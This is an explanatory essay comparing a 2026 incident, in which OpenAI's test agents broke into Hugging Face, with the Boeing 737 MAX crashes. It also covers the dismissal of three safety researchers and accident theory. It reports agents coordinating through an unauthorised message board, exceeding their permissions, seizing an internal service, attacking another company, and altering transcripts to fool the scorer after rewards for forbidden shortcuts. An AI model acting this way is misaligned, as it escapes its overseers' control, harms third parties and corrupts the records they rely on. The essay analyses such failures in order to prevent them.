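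The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

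Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and its team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

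| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that reveals less of its thinking |
| September | OpenAI investigates the suspected leak and asks the three researchers to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses all three in separate meetings at the same time |
| 8 October | The researchers publish a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees |
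| 9 October | OpenAI publishes a statement defending the dismissals |
| Later in October | The Wall Street Journal reports on the leak investigation |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three dismissed researchers' messages with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three researchers deny leaking company secrets to anyone.

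The three researchers each describe a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

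Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

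OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

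Some facts support OpenAI. All three had criticised the company or the industry in public and kept their jobs. Zvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company also had reason to fear spies, since police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging one of its meeting rooms. It agreed with all the recommendations in the researchers' letter, though this was easy because the letter mostly asked it to keep promises it had already made.

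Other facts support the researchers. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. This isn't conclusive, because one investigation can find different misconduct by different people. OpenAI's vagueness is harder to excuse. It can have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but those wouldn't stop it from giving each of them a written explanation, which all three say they never received.

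OpenAI faced a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. He at least knew which act OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could judge whether it justified firing him.

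Nobody outside OpenAI knows what information it thinks the three mishandled, or whether any of it left the company. We also don't know who spoke to The Information. The investigators also questioned other employees, and it would help to know whether any of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

### What the researchers would have to prove

Under SB 53, each researcher would first have to show that the law covered their job. Korbak helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents, so he would probably qualify. Balesni and Wang worked on alignment, and OpenAI could argue that this work has too little to do with managing incidents.

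They would also need to have made a protected report. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive might count if he had reasonable grounds to think that OpenAI's work posed a specific and substantial danger. But a proposal that the whole industry avoid a particular design looks more like policy advice than a report of danger. He would have a stronger case if he had told an executive that a specific OpenAI model was becoming impossible to monitor and explained how that could lead to a catastrophe. A report that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework would also count, even without an immediate danger.

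Wang's main public act was to co-write and sign the summer's letter about pacing AI development. SB 53 protects disclosures to a federal authority. The letter was addressed to the US government, but it gave an opinion about the industry and didn't report what OpenAI was doing. To claim the law's protection, she would need to point to something she had reported inside the company.

SB 53 would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a report. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he spoke to METR. If that was the real reason, the dismissal could be unfair without being illegal under SB 53. To win a claim under that law, he would have to show that his internal warnings were also part of the reason.

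OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them even if they had not given the warnings. It would need to produce the policy they broke and show what they did and how it treated other staff who did the same. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues also used them for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI's case would be much weaker. If it could show that one of the three passed on details of Astra's design, it would probably win, even if some managers were also glad that a critic was leaving.

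The federal bill would remove the argument about job duties, because it covers every employee of an AI company. It would also let the researchers rely on OpenAI's failure to respond to a danger. But it doesn't list outside evaluators either, so Korbak would face the same difficulty over METR.

The EU directive would help the researchers most with proof, because once they showed that they had reported a breach, OpenAI would have to justify dismissing them. But they would still need a breach to report, and the AI Act doesn't ban designs that hide a model's reasoning. It does require developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks, and a researcher could argue that OpenAI was failing to do so. That argument would be new, and a court would hear it only if the job came under an EU country's law.

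### Staff who work with outside evaluators

Most employees can stay out of trouble by telling outsiders nothing, but those who work with outside evaluators can't, because evaluators need information to make their assessments. These employees have to decide many times a day how much to say, and their employer can review all those decisions later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee sends an evaluator 200 messages during an inquiry, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing something a manager will later call a breach. The chance that she sends at least one such message is 63%. If clear rules cut the chance per message to 0.05%, the chance of at least one falls to about 10%. Without such rules, a company that wants to dismiss a careful employee for other reasons can probably find a breach, just as investigators can nearly always find a worker who broke a rule before an accident.

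Model designs cause the most trouble, because the same facts can be both a trade secret and important evidence about safety. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past negotiations says this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. The overlap also caused friction inside OpenAI during the Hugging Face inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

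The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has such a rule for METR, so its employees don't have to guess how a manager would react. They should share information with METR's team except in certain categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

A clear rule like Anthropic's can also block scrutiny of safety risks. Balesni's main concern was architecture, so a similar rule at OpenAI would have made clear what he couldn't discuss, but it would have kept METR from examining the danger he was worried about. A better rule would let a few evaluators see sensitive designs under strict security and publish their judgement of whether a design makes a model harder to monitor, but not the details of the design.

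OpenAI's terms for its November evaluators give staff some clarity but little privacy. According to terms quoted by Zvi, Apollo Research can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who aren't on the approved list, so an employee who wants to report a problem with her own manager might have to identify herself first. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help more.

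A company could reduce the danger to these employees with a fairly short document. It would list what they may share freely, what they may share only with approval, what they must never share, and which messaging apps they may use. It would name the person who gives approval and set a deadline for an answer, perhaps one working day during an urgent inquiry. In it, the company would also promise not to punish anyone who followed the rules or who promptly reported an honest mistake, much as American pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting their own errors.

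OpenAI already says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it would give up little by putting that in writing. A clear rule would also protect the company if an employee knowingly broke it, because OpenAI could point to the exact sentence and her colleagues would have less reason to fear the same treatment.

Someone outside the employee's chain of command would still need to apply the rule. A manager who wants to stop an embarrassing inquiry could refuse every request for approval, or treat an honest mistake as deliberate. A company could let the evaluator see refused requests and the reasons for them, and give a dismissed employee a written explanation that a board committee has to review. Wang fears that staff will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right,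 an evaluator with a desk in the building and access to every model could still miss problems that employees would otherwise have mentioned.

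## How the factors combine, and how far the lessons carry over to AI

Each of the four factors can weaken the others. For example, a company with a sound testing rule may still skip the test because the person who applies the rule answers to a manager with a deadline. Two disasters at Boeing show this in unusual detail, because Congress obtained the company's internal documents. The record of the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is much less detailed.

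### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases, one faulty sensor fed wrong readings to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

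The fullest account of the organisational causes is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee. It had no Republican endorsement, but its most important claims rest on Boeing's own documents.

Delivery pressure came first. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which used much less fuel than existing models, and airlines soon ordered hundreds. Boeing gave up the idea of an entirely new aircraft and launched an updated 737 in August 2011 because that was quicker and cheaper.

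Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the new model without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required this training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

This promise gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. At a 2013 meeting, staff worried that the aviation regulator, the FAA, might demand more certification work and training if they called MCAS a new function, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an older system. In 2016, FAA training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual, without knowing that Boeing was making it much more powerful.

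The FAA's certification rules should have exposed this, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to about 1,500 Boeing employees. These "authorised representatives" were supposed to act for the FAA, although Boeing paid them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. One representative approved the plan for describing MCAS.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and he called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

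The four people with a duty to the regulator had the same employer and the same reasons to worry about their careers, so whatever silenced one was likely to silence the others. This made them a weaker safeguard than four independent people would have been. If each had an independent 50% chance of speaking up, all four would stay silent only about 6% of the time. In a 2016 Boeing survey of authorised representatives, 39% of those who answered said they had seen possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

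Employees without a formal safety role had little more success. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged him to stop production. When Pierson said that the military had shut down operations for less, the executive replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Investigators haven't traced either crash to a mistake at the factory, so this exchange is better evidence of Boeing's priorities than of what caused the crashes.

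Before the crashes, most outside pressure made matters worse. Airlines wanted cheap training, and Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, about three months after the FAA's estimate, and dozens of countries followed. Pressure from foreign regulators and public alarm led the United States to ground it on 13 March, three days after the crash.

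Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to avoid simulator training, and therefore to play down MCAS. Delegating checks to Boeing's employees then weakened the FAA's rules, because the people who knew the most depended on Boeing for their jobs. More rules of the same kind would probably have helped little, since the FAA could have delegated those checks too. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who may act as authorised representatives and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. This is a better remedy because it changes the incentives of the people who apply the rules.

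The four factors don't fully explain the crashes. A repair shop had wrongly calibrated the sensor on the Indonesian plane, and Indonesian investigators also found faults in the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. Comparing the readings of two sensors, an ordinary engineering precaution, could have prevented both crashes.

### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

During OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

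| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
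| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI set the limits on this test itself. California's SB 53 doesn't specify how to contain a hacking test. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames, which was an internal prototype.

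OpenAI switched off safeguards that it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to run such a test, but it makes close supervision more important. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. It was not running them on these tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

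OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, but even a less reliable monitor would have been better than none.

The information also didn't reach the people who needed it. When staff repaired the damaged service in early July, the people leading the repair didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests two days later. This only loosely resembles the normalisation of deviance, because people can't get used to a warning they have never heard. Boeing staff deliberately kept information from the regulator, but nothing OpenAI, METR or Redwood Research has published suggests that anyone at OpenAI hid the early signs.

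OpenAI's summary of the incident doesn't discuss whether release dates influenced these decisions. The main evidence that they did is the New York Times report, described earlier, that executives put speed ahead of two employees' concerns about monitoring. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concludes that a greedy company caused the disaster and that its management should go. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it doesn't show that a deadline influenced the on-call staff on 27 June.

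The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company, who said staff began complaining to its leaders before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. The complaints concerned the theft of secrets, not AI agents escaping, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

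OpenAI's summary also leaves out how the company rewards staff who stop a test, so we can't tell whether the on-call team had anything to lose by doing so. It gives more detail about the models, which had sometimes earned rewards in training for reaching an answer by a forbidden route. In the hacking test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had given the agents little reason to give up on an impossible task. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, much as a company might reward a crew for reporting a near miss.

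Social pressure came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reports. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. In August it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to The Indian Express. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI made them only after the attack.

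### Who investigates

When an American airliner crashes, a federal board independent of the airline and the manufacturer investigates, and it can demand evidence by law. No such body exists for AI. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research and decided what they would examine. It excluded its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems, so outsiders have not checked the company's account of who knew what.

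OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that it marked every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures makes them more credible, but a board with legal powers wouldn't need to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

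Even basic facts about the AI attack on Hugging Face are still missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

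An investigation should also cover deadlines, staffing and how managers respond to warnings, as the House report on Boeing did. Staff would have to feel safe talking to investigators. They may feel less safe at OpenAI now because, according to KJZZ, two of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October had helped investigate the intrusion.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, which Perrow calls complex interaction. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have no time to intervene. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because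 people usually have time to fix a mistake in one department before it causes further problems.

Perrow thought no management structure could handle both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control, because improvising in one place can cause trouble elsewhere. Extra safeguards can also add new ways to fail. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety measure in the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

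A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to have escaped this problem. On American aircraft carriers, crews land jets every minute or so on a short, crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. They normally follow a strict hierarchy, but when work gets intense, whoever knows the most makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers called such groups *high-reliability organisations*.

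The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons. He had expected to find high reliability but found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off an alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed jets believing war had begun. Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, although no weapon had gone off by accident. The high-reliability school could reply that an officer stopped the jets before they took off.

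Both schools agree that accidents come from complexity, as Kroll and colleagues point out, but they disagree about whether more controls help or just add complexity. Leveson argues that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard altogether is better still, because it makes the system both simpler and safer.

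The Hugging Face intrusion involved complex interactions, because agents in separate tests combined their work in ways nobody had planned. But the coupling was loose at first. OpenAI had two weeks between the 27 June alert and the break-in, and stopping a test costs far less than shutting down a reactor. By Perrow's criteria, the accident was therefore avoidable. Coupling could become much tighter as companies use more agents, because agents can act faster than an on-call engineer can read an alert.

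AI companies meet few of the conditions that researchers found in high-reliability organisations. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because it has published the most about its failures.

| Condition | At AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders put safety ahead of output | Sometimes; OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents |
| Staff have long practice with a stable technology | Rarely; new models arrive every few months |
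| Staff close to the work can stop it | Partly; OpenAI made this clearer after the intrusion |
| Independent backups catch a failure | Weak before the intrusion, when OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off these tests |
| Staff treat small anomalies as warnings | Not reliably; the signs in May and June didn't stop the tests |

David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety employee, argues that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear power or aviation, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies could fix most of the weaknesses in the table without a technical breakthrough. The lack of a stable technology is the exception. Carrier crews became reliable by repeating the same operation thousands of times, but a company that keeps changing its models can't do that.

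### What accident studies leave out

Almost everything in the two cases comes from people who already knew the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events and told some of them what had happened. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The alert on 27 June looks like an obvious warning now, but to judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had received and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's summary includes neither number.

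Investigators also study organisations that had accidents and ignore similar ones that didn't. In an invented example, 80 of an industry's 100 companies are under heavy deadline pressure.

| Effect of pressure | Accidents at the 80 pressured companies | Accidents at the 20 calm companies | Share of accidents with pressure present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Doubles the risk | 8 | 1 | 89% |

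An investigator who studied only the accidents would find deadline pressure behind most of them in either case. With nine or ten accidents to examine, she couldn't tell whether the share was 80% or 89%. She would need to compare accident rates at companies with and without deadline pressure, as the studies of inspections and earnings targets did.

High-reliability research has the opposite problem, because it studies organisations chosen for their success. An aircraft carrier's habits may explain its good record, but other ships with the same habits may have had accidents, and some safe ships may have been lucky.

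All the leading AI developers are racing one another, so researchers also lack a comparison group under less pressure. If companies shared their records, researchers could instead compare releases by the same company, for example by checking whether models tested for less time caused more trouble later. Even then, a record without accidents would be little evidence of safety, as it was for the space shuttle's early flights.

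### Six lessons and a dispute about extinction

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is much less exceptional than its developers believe. They identify six "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters.

| Lesson | Earlier case | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers can't veto them |
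| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and release unfinished products widely |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters instead of managing the whole system |
| Blame falls on the operator | Uber's self-driving car | A "human in the loop" takes responsibility without real control |

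An organisation can get rid of a warning without silencing anyone. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would badly damage the bank, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company could get rid of a warning in a similar way by raising the threshold at which a test result counts as dangerous.

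The six lessons fit the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well, especially the first and fifth. But they are broad enough to fit almost any disaster. Kroll and colleagues also chose their cases from disasters, so the list has the selection problem described above. It is more useful as a set of questions for managers than as a theory of which companies will fail.

They also warn against assuming that a company can simply install a safety culture. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the effect of a warning depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on it, even at a loss. Workshops on speaking up change very little if the product manager still decides whether to act on a warning.

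Their best example of such an agreement comes from the software industry itself. Many large internet companies give each service an "error budget", a limit on how much it may fail. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and leads to a formal review.

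AI companies could use the same method for some safety problems, such as agents that exceed their permissions during tests. If the number of these incidents in a month passed a limit, the company would delay new training. The method wouldn't work for catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable. Staff would also have a reason not to count borderline cases, just as bonuses for low injury rates can lead workers to hide sprained wrists.

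Kroll and colleagues are less convincing on extinction. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself" and criticise the focus on hypothetical future inventions because they think it draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. One American healthcare program, for example, used past medical spending to estimate how sick patients were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money had been spent on their care for the same illnesses.

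Kroll and colleagues name Hendrycks among the writers who assume that AI is so new that traditional ideas about safety won't work, but this describes his later work poorly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* builds on Leveson's work, which they also recommend. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside treat organisational failures as one of four main sources of catastrophe and use Challenger and Chernobyl as examples. They argue, in effect, that safety science exists partly to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet, and that nobody would be able to apply the lessons of an irreversible one.

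The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports both sides. It began with ordinary organisational failures of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe. But it also involved agents that worked together to get around their developer's controls without any human telling them to, which many people would have called hypothetical a few years earlier. Kroll and colleagues are right about method, since a better-behaved model alone won't protect a company that misses its own alerts. That is a reason to apply their methods to extreme risks, and they give no good reason to leave those risks out.

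### Where AI differs from older industries

Some older methods carry over to AI quite directly. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's work. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, diagrams who controls what and who reports to whom, looks for decisions that could be dangerous, and then asks how each could come about. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on a hospital warning system, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. The main steps worked for all three, with some changes.

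An analyst applying the method to Hugging Face would single out the decision to stop a test. Somebody had the power to stop it in early July, but that person never learned what a team had seen in May. The analyst could have spotted the missing channel between them beforehand from the diagram, without predicting how the agents would get out.

The differences in the following table limit how much else carries over, though the last one helps.

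| Difference | Rules | Social pressure | Delivery pressure | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models change within months | Detailed rules soon go out of date | Public attention moves to the next release | A few weeks' delay can cost a company its lead | Launching pays better than maintenance |
| People don't agree on what counts as failure | Companies set much of the standard themselves | Outsiders can't easily compare companies | A team in a hurry can declare its tests finished | Companies can't easily pay for safety results |
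| Danger can begin before release | Approval at release comes too late | The public sees nothing unless someone speaks | Training continues without a clear moment to stop | Customers can't punish what they don't see |
| A model may adapt to its tests | A pass proves less | Good results may reassure people wrongly | Thorough tests take longer | Rewarding high scores can encourage cheating |
| Companies can record nearly everything | Inspectors could check the logs | Outsiders can publish evidence | Staff can investigate and retest quickly | A company can see who raised an alarm and who ignored it |

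Rapid change undermines prescriptive rules the most. Airliners of the same design fly for decades, so regulators can learn from one crash and apply the lesson to thousands of later flights. But a rule about a particular AI model may be obsolete before it is finished. Rules about who may stop a test or who must be told about an alert should last longer, because they don't depend on how the model works.

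A deeper problem is that people don't agree on what counts as failure in AI. Everyone agrees that an airliner shouldn't crash, but Rismani and colleagues point out that people dispute which harms from AI count and how much harm is acceptable. This makes licences, bonuses and public comparisons harder to design. It doesn't excuse inaction, though. Regulators could begin with outcomes that almost nobody would defend, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers.

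An AI agent, unlike a rubber seal, may behave differently because it is being inspected. During the intrusion, agents tried to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. An inspector should still take evidence from a system the agent can't access, much as the FAA shouldn't rely only on people Boeing can fire.

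Good records are the main advantage AI companies have over older industries. Air crash investigators have to reconstruct the pilots' thinking from voice recordings and the movements of the controls. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. They also don't record what OpenAI's managers were thinking when they let the tests continue, so an investigator would still have to ask the managers.
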